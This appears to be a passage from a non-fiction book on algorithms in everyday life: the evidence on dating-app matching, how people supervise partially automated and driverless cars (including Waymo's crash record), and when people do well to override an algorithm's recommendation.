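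The students were all about the same age, so the study couldn't show whether software would do better with people of mixed ages. A dating app with members from 20 to 70 can surely predict some preferences about age. Joel and colleagues add that attraction might depend on many combinations of traits, each with a tiny effect that would show up only among many thousands of people. Large apps have that many users, and they also have photographs and swipes, which the study did not use. They may predict more than the psychologists could, and they could publish a test to show whether they do.

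Information gathered after two people meet is more useful than information gathered beforehand. In a study summarised in *A Critical Review of the Literature Regarding the Selection of Long-Term Romantic Partners*, 208 singles reported on 1,065 potential partners over seven months. What they said about a particular person predicted their romantic interest in that person much better than their own personalities did. *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating and romantic interest* finds that speed daters' impressions after four-minute dates, including any particular attraction to one person, helped predict whom they went on to date.

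### What the companies claimed

In 2012, five years before the speed-dating paper, Finkel and four other psychologists published a review of the online dating industry's claims. In the Association for Psychological Science's announcement, *Grading The Online Dating Industry*, Finkel said there was "no compelling evidence that any online dating matching algorithm actually works". The reviewers thought such algorithms were unlikely to work even in principle, because the strongest influences on a relationship arise only after two people have met.

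In 2018 Britain's Advertising Standards Authority banned an eHarmony advertisement that promised a "scientifically proven matching system". It found that the company had not shown that its customers had a better chance of lasting love than other people.

Advertisements that cite numbers can also be hard to judge. The German site Parship advertised for years that a single person fell in love through it every 11 minutes. That is about 48,000 people a year. If the site had a million members, fewer than 5 in 100 would fall in love through it each year, and some of them would have fallen in love without it.

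### Predicting whether couples stay happy

A bad predictor of first attraction could still be good at predicting happy marriages. The best test would be to question people before they meet, then follow the couples for years. Joel and colleagues knew of no study that had done this.

*Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (Joel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2020) pooled 43 data sets from 29 laboratories, covering 11,196 existing couples followed for 14 months on average. What people said about their own relationship, such as how committed they thought their partner was, explained about 45 percent of the variation in their satisfaction at the start of the study and up to 18 percent at the end.

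The partner's traits explained only about 5 percent of the variation in satisfaction at the start. Once the researchers knew how someone saw the relationship, neither partner's traits explained much more. No combination of answers explained more than 5 percent of the change in satisfaction, so the researchers could hardly predict from the questionnaires whose relationship would improve or get worse.

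The 45 percent figure is also less impressive than it sounds. Kim, Joel and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting relationship quality with itself?* that one general factor captures most of the variance across 34 common measures of relationships. A person who is happy with her partner tends to report more appreciation, less conflict and better sex, so those answers partly measure the satisfaction they are used to predict. The 2020 team anticipated some of this overlap and left out trust, love, intimacy and passion.

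A dating app cannot ask strangers how they feel about their relationship, so it has to rely on their traits. Traits predicted poorly in this study, but the evidence is not conclusive because all the couples had already chosen each other. Most pairs who would have been miserable together had never become couples, so traits might matter more among strangers than this study could show.

### Why "90 percent accurate" divorce predictions mislead

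The psychologist John Gottman became famous for saying that he could predict divorce with more than 90 percent accuracy after watching couples talk. Such figures typically came from formulas fitted to couples after the researchers knew which ones had divorced. A formula made this way can overfit, matching chance patterns in those couples that don't hold for others. In 2001, Richard Heyman and Amy Smith Slep fitted a divorce formula to half of a large sample and tested it on the other half, where it was much worse at identifying the couples who would separate.

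Accuracy also depends on how rare break-ups are. Hilpert, Vowels and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion dynamic patterns between intimate relationship partners predict their separation two years later*, followed 101 couples, of whom 17 separated. Someone who predicted that every couple would stay together, without observing any of their conversations, would have been right 83 percent of the time.

Even a formula that still works when tested on new couples can give many false warnings. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 couples will divorce within three years and 950 won't. If the formula classifies 90 percent of each group correctly, it will warn 45 couples who will divorce and 95 who won't, so about two-thirds of its warnings will be false.

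Some data sets make the task too easy. *Love First, Know Later* (Shang, Yan and Liu, 2025) reports that logistic regression reached an AUC of 1.00 on a well-known set of divorce questionnaires, meaning that it rated every divorced person more likely to be divorced than any married one. But the divorced participants had answered questions about marriages that were already over, so the result shows that the model could recognise a failed marriage from its description, not that it could predict the failure.

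Some results for couples are real. *Machine learning meets partner matching* cites a questionnaire called ENRICH that predicted break-ups with 80 to 90 percent accuracy in a cross-validated model, but the questionnaire works properly only for people who are already together.

### Two rules for choosing a partner

A person who gives up on prediction still has to decide when to stop looking. The famous *37 percent rule* is to look at the first 37 percent of candidates without choosing anyone, then take the first one who is better than all of them. It assumes that the person will meet a known number of candidates, one at a time and in random order, can compare each only with earlier ones, and cannot go back.

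If she passes over the first *r* of *n* candidates, her chance of ending up with the very best one is

(*r*/*n*) · (1/*r* + 1/(*r* + 1) + … + 1/(*n* − 1))

With ten candidates and *r* = 3, the chance of success is about 40 percent, compared with 10 percent for picking at random. With many candidates, the best value of *r* is about 37 percent of *n*, and the chance of success is also about 37 percent.

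The 37 percent rule maximises only the chance of getting the best candidate, as if second best were worthless. If the best candidate is among the first 37 percent, a woman following the rule rejects everybody afterwards and is left with the last one, whoever that is. Suppose there are 100 candidates, with qualities spread evenly between 0 and 100. Her partner's quality is then 80 on average. If she passes over only the first nine, the average is about 90.

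Real courtship violates most of the other assumptions too. Nobody knows how many candidates there will be. Some people apply the rule to years instead, so that someone who expects to search from 18 to 40 starts choosing seriously at 26, but this assumes that candidates appear at a steady rate. An app may show its most popular profiles first, so the order isn't random. Candidates can also refuse. If each has a 50 percent chance of refusing, the searcher should start making offers after seeing 25 percent of them, and the chance of getting the best one falls to 25 percent as well.

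Herbert Simon's rule, to set a standard and take the first candidate who meets it, needs none of these numbers. Since the right standard is hard to know in advance, it makes sense to adjust it along the way. Someone might look for a partner who has four of the five things that matter most to her, and settle for three after ten first dates without success. She can go wrong by lowering the standard too quickly or by never lowering it. But unlike a compatibility score, the rule lets her judge people after she has met them and see why she said yes.

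### What a company earns when a match succeeds

A user who finds a partner stops paying, which suggests that companies profit from keeping people hopeful and single. In February 2024 six users sued Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, in a federal court in California. They claimed that it had designed its apps to be addictive and to keep people paying. The company, which advertises Hinge as "designed to be deleted", called the suit ridiculous. It said that its business did not depend on advertising or engagement metrics and that it worked to get people on dates and off its apps.

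An accusation in a lawsuit does not show how the apps rank people, and no public evidence shows that Match Group holds back good matches. In an earlier, more concrete case, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2019 that Match.com had sent non-subscribers messages about admirers whose accounts it had already flagged as likely frauds, and that some of them subscribed as a result. Match agreed in 2025 to pay $14 million to settle the case. The complaint was about raising people's hopes to sell subscriptions, not about how the site chose matches.

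The companies' reply makes some sense, because disappointed users leave too. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, and each month 5 percent of subscribers find a partner and 15 percent give up. With 20 percent leaving each month, people stay for five months on average and pay $100. If better matching doubles the share who find a partner to 10 percent and changes nothing else, people stay for four months and pay $80, but if it also cuts the share who give up to 8 percent, they stay for 5.6 months and pay $111. Happy couples may also recommend the app to their friends.

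Only the companies have the figures needed to tell which effect is larger. Recent events suggest that disappointing users loses the companies money. The Los Angeles Times' *Bumble launches AI matchmaker to address widespread dating app burnout* (2026) describes persistent subscriber losses at Match Group and Grindr and slowing revenue at Bumble. *Dating Appdates (Nov 2026)* (Fullerton, 2026) reports that Bumble's owners sold it that month for $1.3 billion, a fraction of its value when it went public.

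### Matchmakers built on language models

Dating companies have responded to these losses with AI. Facebook Dating introduced an assistant and a weekly surprise match in September 2025. In March 2026 Bumble announced a pilot of Dates, an optional assistant that privately interviews users about their values, goals and way of communicating. When it finds two people who seem to fit, it notifies both and summarizes the reasons. It doesn't write their messages. According to the Los Angeles Times, Bumble's founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, previously said she would not have swiped on her own husband's profile, and now believes an AI agent could have brought them together.

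Others have dropped swiping. Known, a new app, matches people after a 30-minute voice interview (Song, 2026, *AI Dating App*). DUO (2026) works entirely through text messages and says that it explains each introduction. Its founders hope to advise people on careers and finances later. Hinge founder Justin McLeod is behind Overtone, a service that plans to do away with dating-app conventions. Fullerton (2026), in *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)*, calls the plan vague. In Singapore, an algorithm called FirstDate matches government workers (Fullerton, 2026, *Dating Appdates Oct '26*).

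None of these reports contains figures on how many introductions led to a relationship. DUO promised "genuinely compatible" people in its launch announcement but gave no results. Bumble said future versions of Dates might ask users how a date went. Until the tool collects such answers, it can't learn from them which of its reasons for a match were good.

These interviews may collect richer information than a profile, but they still rely on what people say about themselves before they meet, which did not predict particular attraction in the speed-dating study. Shang and colleagues had a language model play both people on a simulated date and rate how it went, then compared the ratings with the outcomes of real speed dates. Using only information from before the date, the simulation had an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, and logistic regression had 0.61. They suggest that the data were too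 sparse to allow better predictions. A long interview might give such a model more to work with, but this still needs to be tested.

Simulation looks more promising for couples. In *RELATE-Sim*, Yue, Xu and colleagues (2025) had language models act out turning points, such as an argument or a move to another city, for 101 real couples. The model then correctly predicted whether a couple would still be together two years later in 64 percent of cases, compared with 49 percent when it had only descriptions of the partners. The true gain could be anywhere from 2 to 29 percentage points. The researchers compared the result with a coin toss, which is easy to beat. In a sample with as few break-ups as Hilpert's, always predicting that a couple will last would be right in well over 64 percent of cases. The data also came from research on substance use, and the researchers stress that RELATE-Sim is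 not a matchmaking algorithm.

A persuasive explanation of why two people are compatible could itself help them get on. In 2014 OkCupid revealed that it had told some badly matched pairs that they were an excellent match. These pairs were more likely to keep a conversation going than badly matched pairs who saw their true score. A user who gets on well with somebody after reading why they are compatible therefore cannot tell how much the explanation contributed.

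### A wider pool

Dating apps help people meet. The sociologist Michael Rosenfeld and two colleagues estimated that about 39 percent of heterosexual American couples who got together in 2017 had met online, more than had met through friends. People who are looking for a same-sex partner, live in a small town or have recently moved may have few other ways to find out who is available.

A dating app can help someone find a partner by letting her meet more people, even if it can't predict who suits her. Suppose one in 100 of the single people she could meet would suit her and like her back. If she meets ten new people a year, finding one of them will take ten years on average. An app that lets her meet 50 a year would cut that to two years, even if it chose them at random. Filters for age, distance or wanting children can improve the odds further, and she can set those herself and see what they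 do.

The ranking still affects whom she meets, because nobody can read every profile in a city. She can't check the people the app left out, but she can rely less on its compatibility scores for the rest by arranging a short meeting early to see for herself whether they get on, instead of studying profiles or exchanging messages for weeks.

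## Cars that drive themselves and the people meant to supervise them

A car that steers itself can drift into oncoming traffic within two seconds, and many such cars rely on a person to stop them in time. Their safety therefore depends both on how well the software drives and on how well people supervise it.

### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering association, divides driving automation into six levels. The descriptions of Levels 2 to 5 below follow *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers.

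| Level | What the car does | Who must watch the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or brakes in an emergency at most | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | The driver, at all times |
| 3 | Drives itself under certain conditions | The car, but a person must take over when it asks |
| 4 | Drives itself under certain conditions | The car |
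| 5 | Drives itself everywhere | The car |

The levels of automation describe how the driver and the car divide the work of driving, not how well the car drives. Level 2, or *partial automation*, is what ordinary buyers can get. More than half of the new models on sale in 2023 offered it, according to IIHS (2024). Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are examples. Level 3 cars are very rare, Level 4 cars mostly work as taxis, and nobody has built a Level 5 car.

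### A takeover, step by step

At 120 km/h a car covers 33 metres every second. Suppose a Level 3 car on a motorway reaches roadworks where it cannot follow the lane markings, while the woman in the driver's seat is reading her email. The times below are invented but plausible.

| Step | Seconds | Metres travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The car sounds an alarm, and she looks up | 1 | 33 |
| She puts the phone down, takes the wheel and finds the pedals | 2 | 67 |
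| She works out where the lanes, the other cars and the danger are | 4 | 133 |
| She checks the mirrors and decides what to do | 2 | 67 |
| She steers or brakes | 1 | 33 |
| **Total** | **10** | **333** |

At about 120 km/h, a car needs 79 metres to stop under hard braking. A driver who is watching the road and reacts in 1.5 seconds needs about 130 metres in all. If she has looked away while the car drives itself, the car must recognise the problem more than 400 metres ahead to give her time to take over and stop. Almost half of the difference is the distance the car covers while she works out what the traffic around her is doing. If she had been watching, she would already know, for example, that a motorcycle had been behind her left shoulder for a minute.

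Under the United Nations rule for Level 3 lane-keeping systems, the car must normally give the driver ten seconds to take over before it starts to stop by itself. At first the rule allowed such systems only up to 60 km/h, a speed at which a car travels 167 metres in ten seconds. Ten seconds is not enough for every driver. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers under no pressure took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control. At 120 km/h, a car travels almost 900 metres in 26 seconds.

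Level 2 systems have no such waiting period, and they sometimes give no warning. They can only sound an alarm if they detect that something is wrong. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The car had not recognised the lorry, so it neither braked nor warned him.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this predicament in 1983 in "Ironies of Automation," a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they cannot automate, which are watching the system and stepping in when it fails.

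Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Stepping in is also hard, because the system usually fails in unusual situations. The person has to handle the most difficult moments without a warm-up and with less recent practice than someone who did the job all day.

Improving the system can make supervision worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a commuter drives 10,000 miles a year with a system that makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles. He soon learns to watch it and catches 99 of the 100 mistakes. The next version makes a mistake only every 5,000 miles. After months without incident he has stopped paying much attention, and he catches one of the two mistakes. The software now makes one-fiftieth as many mistakes, but one a year still gets past him.

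Airliners have flown on autopilot for decades and are extremely safe, but their pilots have advantages that a commuter supervising a self-driving car lacks. They rehearse failures in simulators, work in pairs and, at cruising altitude, often have minutes to sort out a problem.

People paid to supervise a self-driving car can also stop paying attention. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee supervising it was looking at her phone. The car's sensors had first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic stops, and relied on the employee to intervene.

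### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

A watchful driver with a Level 2 system might still be safer than a driver alone, because the system keeps the car centred in its lane and farther from the car in front. IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, looked for this benefit in Nissan and BMW models from 2013 to 2019.

Nissan Rogues with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8 percent fewer insurance claims for damage to other vehicles than Rogues without them. Adding Nissan's partial automation system did not reduce those claims further. But claims records do not include the type of road where a crash happened, so a benefit on motorways could be hidden by the many minor crashes in town.

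Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore turned to police reports from 17 states. Rogues with emergency braking ran into the car in front 49 percent less often than Rogues with no such features, and Rogues that also had partial automation did so 62 percent less often. But the advantage of the cars with partial automation was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to switch the system on and its lane-centring often doesn't work, so something else about the cars or their owners had to be responsible. Better headlights were one possible explanation, because Rogues with the system were more likely to have them and the differences were greatest in the dark. Among BMWs, partial automation made no significant difference to how often cars left their lane.

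Neither organisation could tell whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and newer systems may be better. The safety benefit buyers might expect from partial automation has not appeared, and IIHS president David Harkey compared the technology to power windows, a convenience feature. The evidence does not show that partial automation causes crashes.

### How drivers learn to satisfy the monitor

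Carmakers try to keep Level 2 drivers attentive with reminders. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes research by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on how these reminders affect drivers' habits over a month.

Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. At the time, the car checked their attention only by measuring turning force on the steering wheel. It gave 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. In about half of these cases the driver had a hand on the wheel but was not applying enough force to register. Between the first and fourth weeks, initial reminders became 26 percent more frequent, but warnings that escalated because the driver didn't respond fell by 64 percent. The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time. They also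 looked away from the road more often around the reminders and took their hands off the wheel again sooner afterwards.

A nudge of the steering wheel is a weak sign of attention, much as a click is a weak sign of what a person wants, and drivers learned to produce nudges. Fourteen people are too few to show how common this is, and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16 Autopilot lockouts. But a study of 29 volunteers in a Volvo had similar results. They ate, groomed themselves or used their phones more often with the car's Pilot Assist system on than when driving unaided, and in one group these distractions took up more than 30 percent of the time. An earlier IIHS study, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, found that after a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

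Better monitoring of drivers is possible. InsuranceNewsNet's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* describes how IIHS engineers test monitoring by covering the camera that watches the driver or giving the driver a foam block the size of a phone to hold. They rated nearly all of the first 14 systems poor. Another approach is to keep the driver involved by letting them steer a little within the lane without switching the system off. Owners of cars that allow this were 40 to 48 percent less likely than others to say that they would keep their hands off the wheel in a tense situation, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. This result is based on owners' answers rather than observations of their driving.

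American authorities had reached similar conclusions. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that turning force on the wheel was a poor measure of a driver's attention. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, investigated Autopilot for more than two years. In December 2023 Tesla recalled over two million cars to add stronger warnings through a software update. The following April, NHTSA reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part. It also opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

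### The verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Expert Institute, McGee had engaged Autopilot earlier in the drive but then pressed the accelerator to exceed the speed limit, which disabled the cruise control's braking.

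In August 2025 a Miami jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, according to Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm. It set the compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and added $200 million to punish the company. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement offer (Fortune, 2025).

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That cap would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation. The victims' side answered that the jury had enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's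 safety. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that in November Tesla again blamed McGee's recklessness and denied any defect.

Both accounts of the crash can be true, and the jury's split suggests it thought so. When McGee pressed the pedal, he took back part of the driving and left the rest to a system that would no longer brake. A person who doesn't know which parts of a task he is currently doing himself cannot supervise the others. One case involving one driver and one 2019 car is little evidence of how often this happens.

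### Gigerenzer's prediction and the story of the tanks

In Fractal's *Human decision making in the time of growing automation*, Gigerenzer predicts that even with better software there will be no cars that can drive everywhere without a human backup (Level 5), because human drivers are unpredictable and AI copes badly with uncertainty. He expects cars that can do so only in restricted areas (Level 4). To benefit from them, he argues, people would have to make the environment more stable and their own behaviour more predictable, and humans may eventually no longer be allowed to drive.

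This forecast applies his stable-world principle to roads, and it has precedents. Driverless metros have run since the 1980s on tracks that nobody else may enter. Pedestrians in American cities used the whole road until cars arrived and the authorities restricted where people could cross.

Gigerenzer uses the "Russian Tank Fallacy", as New Books Network calls it in its summary of his 2022 book, to explain why a car that has learned to drive in one place may fail in another. In the usual version of the story, an army trains a neural network to recognise tanks in photographs. The network does perfectly, even on photographs that the researchers had held back from training, but fails in the field. The pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. In another version, the network has to tell Russian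 tanks from American ones and learns to recognise blurry photographs.

The experiment may never have happened. The writer Gwern Branwen, who considers it an urban legend, collected many versions and found that the details kept changing and that no one could point to a published account. But the kind of failure it describes is real. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues reported that networks trained to find pneumonia on chest X-rays often did worse on images from other hospitals, and could tell almost perfectly which hospital an image came from.

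The story suggests a test for self-driving cars. If the software has learned the quirks of Phoenix rather than how to drive, its record should get worse when the company takes it to other cities.

### The record of the driverless taxis

Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At these rates, Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance. Waymo also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with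 serious or fatal injuries.

These are the company's own figures. The main outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS's July release. Teoh and colleagues started with the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, which at the time included a car scraping its underside on a driveway. Human drivers report far fewer incidents, so the researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Of the 736 crashes, 159 met this test, and 64 of these involved a Waymo without a driver. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers for all such crashes and 81 percent lower for crashes with injuries.

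| Who counted | Miles without a driver | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, humans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | about 50 million | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

The percentages agree almost exactly, but Waymo's human rate is two and a half times as high. Waymo says on its safety page that it corrects for the roughly one in three injury crashes that people never report, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous. Both steps are reasonable, but they have a large effect on the rate. In San Francisco, Waymo's human rate was 7.25, compared with 1.27 in the IIHS study.

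The comparison least favorable to Waymo sets its own rate of 0.67 against the lower human rate of 1.49. This is unfair to Waymo, because its 0.67 includes minor injuries that Teoh and colleagues would have left out, but its cars still have 55 percent fewer injury crashes. The exact size of the advantage is uncertain, but it is hard to choose counts that eliminate it.

The outside check was not fully independent, since Waymo supplied both its mileage and its crash reports. No law requires companies to publish their mileage, and the others in the study did not publish usable figures, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. The results therefore apply only to Waymo. One rival, Cruise, ended driverless operation in October 2023, the same month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

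### Objections to the comparison

Some critics say the comparison mostly shows the effect of emergency braking, because the average human-driven car is older and lacks it, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). That may explain part of the advantage. But the difference is greatest at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404. Braking for the car ahead cannot explain most of that difference.

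The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. A sober, alert driver who rides in a Waymo instead therefore lowers their crash risk by less than 82 percent, and nobody has measured how much less. Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself mean that the cars are safe.

Nobody was in the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, so there were fewer people to injure. Of the crashes with someone in the Waymo, 45 percent caused or may have caused an injury, compared with 19 percent of the others. If the empty cars' crashes had been as harmful as those of the occupied cars, Waymo would have had about 0.58 crashes with an actual or possible injury per million miles, still about a third of the human rate of 1.71.

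The second complication is that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. If half of its miles were empty everywhere, Waymo would have 1.34 injury crashes for every million miles with a passenger, which is 64 percent below the human rate. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic from robotaxis could reduce or even reverse the benefit to the public.

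Deaths are too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers. Human drivers in the IIHS comparison were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, cars that drive 50 million miles would be in about one. The study found none for Waymo, but a fleet with the human rate would also have had none one time in three. Over 271 million miles, the expected number would be about six, which is still few enough for chance to matter.

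### Recalls and unusual situations

Crash rates also leave out some mistakes. In December 2023 two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other, because a tow truck was pulling it at an odd angle and the software misjudged where it would go. Waymo recalled the software by updating every car. It issued another recall in 2024 after a car hit a utility pole, and one in December 2025 after cars in several places drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off.

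Human drivers make errors like these too, but when one person misjudges a towed truck, other drivers do not become more likely to do the same. Every Waymo in a city can have the same flaw on the same day, although one software update can also fix it in all of them. The school-bus violations hardly show up in the injury statistics because the cars usually hit nobody, but they could have hit a child.

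Waymo's cars can also request advice from remote staff. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out many traffic lights at once. The cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but many first sent requests for a human to confirm, and the requests piled up. Cars stood still at intersections, and Waymo suspended the service. This is a mild case of what Bainbridge described, since the software depended on human help most when something unusual happened in many places at once.

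### Did the roads have to change?

Gigerenzer's forecast about Level 5 has held so far, but his argument about Level 4 has held up less well. Waymo's cars stay within areas the company has mapped, yet the people there have not become more predictable. San Francisco has cyclists, tourists and double-parked vans, and it did not rebuild its streets for robotaxis. Waymo chose an area and learned it in detail, which is a much smaller adjustment than banning human drivers.

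Waymo's record has also held up in new cities, contrary to what the tank story would suggest. In Austin the IIHS study found a slightly higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, but Waymo had only two crashes there, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate. By Waymo's count, its cars had 79 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in Austin, based on 15.8 million miles through March 2026, and 86 percent fewer in Atlanta, based on 5.4 million miles.

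However, these cities are similar in many ways, and none gets much snow. The comparisons also leave out freeways, and Waymo could not match the times of day when its cars and human drivers were on the road. The company itself decides when a city is ready, after test drives with specialists on board. A good record in Austin is therefore weak evidence of how the cars would perform in a Boston snowstorm.

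It is also hard to say what the stable-world principle predicts here. If the streets of San Francisco count as an uncertain environment, a complex system has done well where the principle predicts it should struggle. If they count as stable because the cars have driven there so often, the result fits the principle, but then nobody can tell whether a place is stable until the software has been tried there. The towed truck and the dark traffic lights suggest a narrower version, that driverless cars are most likely to fail in situations that are rare in their past data.

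### Supervising a car or riding in one

A driver with partial automation formally keeps more control, because she can steer, brake or switch the system off at any moment. But partial automation weakens one of the four conditions of control, the ability to correct errors in time, because that depends on her staying attentive and the system gives her reasons not to. If she has looked away when the car fails to detect a lorry, she may brake too late.

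A passenger in a driverless taxi does none of the driving. He chooses the destination and can ask the car to pull over, but he cannot prevent a crash. Nobody expects him to supervise the car, a job that people do badly. The company and the authorities control errors instead, as when California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after the pedestrian crash. He can judge how well the system does only if the company publishes how many miles its cars have driven.

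Driverless taxis have a better safety record than partly automated cars. Waymo's cars had less than half as many injury crashes as human drivers even on the least favourable count, whereas researchers have found no clear benefit from partial automation beyond that of emergency braking. But drivers mostly use partial automation on motorways, and the taxis' record comes from different roads, so the comparison does not show which would be safer on the same trip.

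People who want to keep driving can instead let software supervise them. Automatic emergency braking acts only when a crash is close, and it does not wait for the driver to respond. This avoids the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described, because boredom does not affect software, and the evidence for it is stronger than for partial automation. Emergency braking prevents only some kinds of crash, but the driver makes all the other decisions and stays in practice.

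## How well people judge when to follow an algorithm, and what happens to their own skills

A driver supervising a partly automated car may have a second or two to correct it, but most software gives people far more time to consider a recommendation, such as a route or a chatbot's answer, before rejecting it. Whether the extra time helps them depends on which recommendations they reject.

### The arithmetic of overriding

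A woman who cycles to work uses an app that forecasts whether it will rain on her way home. On 80 of 100 days she goes by the app. On the other 20 she ignores it and goes by the look of the sky. The app would have been right on 16 of those 20 days, and she is right on 13, so overriding it costs her three correct decisions. In general,

gain = share of cases overridden × (own accuracy on them − the system's accuracy on them)

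Here, that is 0.20 × (0.65 − 0.80) = −0.03, or three days in a hundred.

Only the days on which she and the app disagree affect the result. The 20 days might break down like this:

| | App right | App wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She is right | 11 | 2 |
| She is wrong | 5 | 2 |

They disagree on seven days, and she is right on two of them. On a yes/no question, overriding the algorithm improves accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of the disagreements.

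The formula doesn't include her overall record against the app. If the app had been right on only 10 of the 20 days she picked, her 13 correct answers would have been a gain of three, even if the app was much more accurate than she was on the other 80. A person who is worse than a system overall can still improve on it if she can tell where it is likely to be wrong.

The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose she carried a raincoat needlessly on the five days she was wrong, and on the two days she was right, she stayed dry when following the app would have left her soaked. If carrying a raincoat counts as 1 point of harm and a soaking as 5, overriding the app caused 5 points of harm and prevented 10, so it made sense even though she was wrong more often than the app.

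### When a person knows something the system doesn't

Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a justified override, in which a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema, but he has broken his leg. The case for overriding is strong because a broken leg almost certainly keeps him at home and is so rare that the formula's past data may not include one. Noticing it takes no special intuition, since anyone can see the plaster cast.

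Most supposed exceptions are weaker. Suppose the formula is right on 90 percent of evenings, and a colleague overrules it on ten evenings when she thinks she has spotted a special reason. Two of the reasons are real broken legs. On the other eight evenings he only looked tired or mentioned a deadline, and the formula is as accurate as ever. By overruling it all ten times, she gains two correct predictions and loses 6.4 on average. She would do better than the formula only if more than four in nine of her exceptions were real. If the formula were right on only 60 percent of evenings, she would need more than one in six to be real, so people can reasonably overrule a poor system much more freely than a good one.

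Real exceptions are probably more common in private life than in the clinics Meehl studied, because the person deciding knows her own circumstances best. A film service may have years of her viewing history but no record that her mother is visiting tonight. A navigation app may have data on every traffic jam in the city but not on the passenger who gets sick on winding roads. She can tell a chatbot these things, which removes her advantage in information, but she still has to judge whether the answer takes them into account.

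### Giving up on an algorithm after seeing it err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) begin *Algorithm Aversion* with a driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic, arrives 20 minutes late and shrugs it off. They suggest that if her satnav had made the same mistake, she would hesitate to use it again.

In the first of their five studies, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They used real applicants' data, such as test scores and interview ratings, to estimate the percentile each had later reached among classmates. A statistical model made the same estimates from the same data. Some participants first went through 15 practice cases and saw the true results next to their own estimates, the model's, or both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own estimates or the model's would determine their pay for ten more cases, at $1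 for each estimate within 5 percentiles of the truth.

When people saw both their own results and the model's in practice cases, their forecasts missed by 27 percentiles on average and the model's by 23. Betting on the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on themselves. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Across all five studies, 83 percent of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to bet on it. The same pattern appeared in a task about airline passengers, where participants' errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

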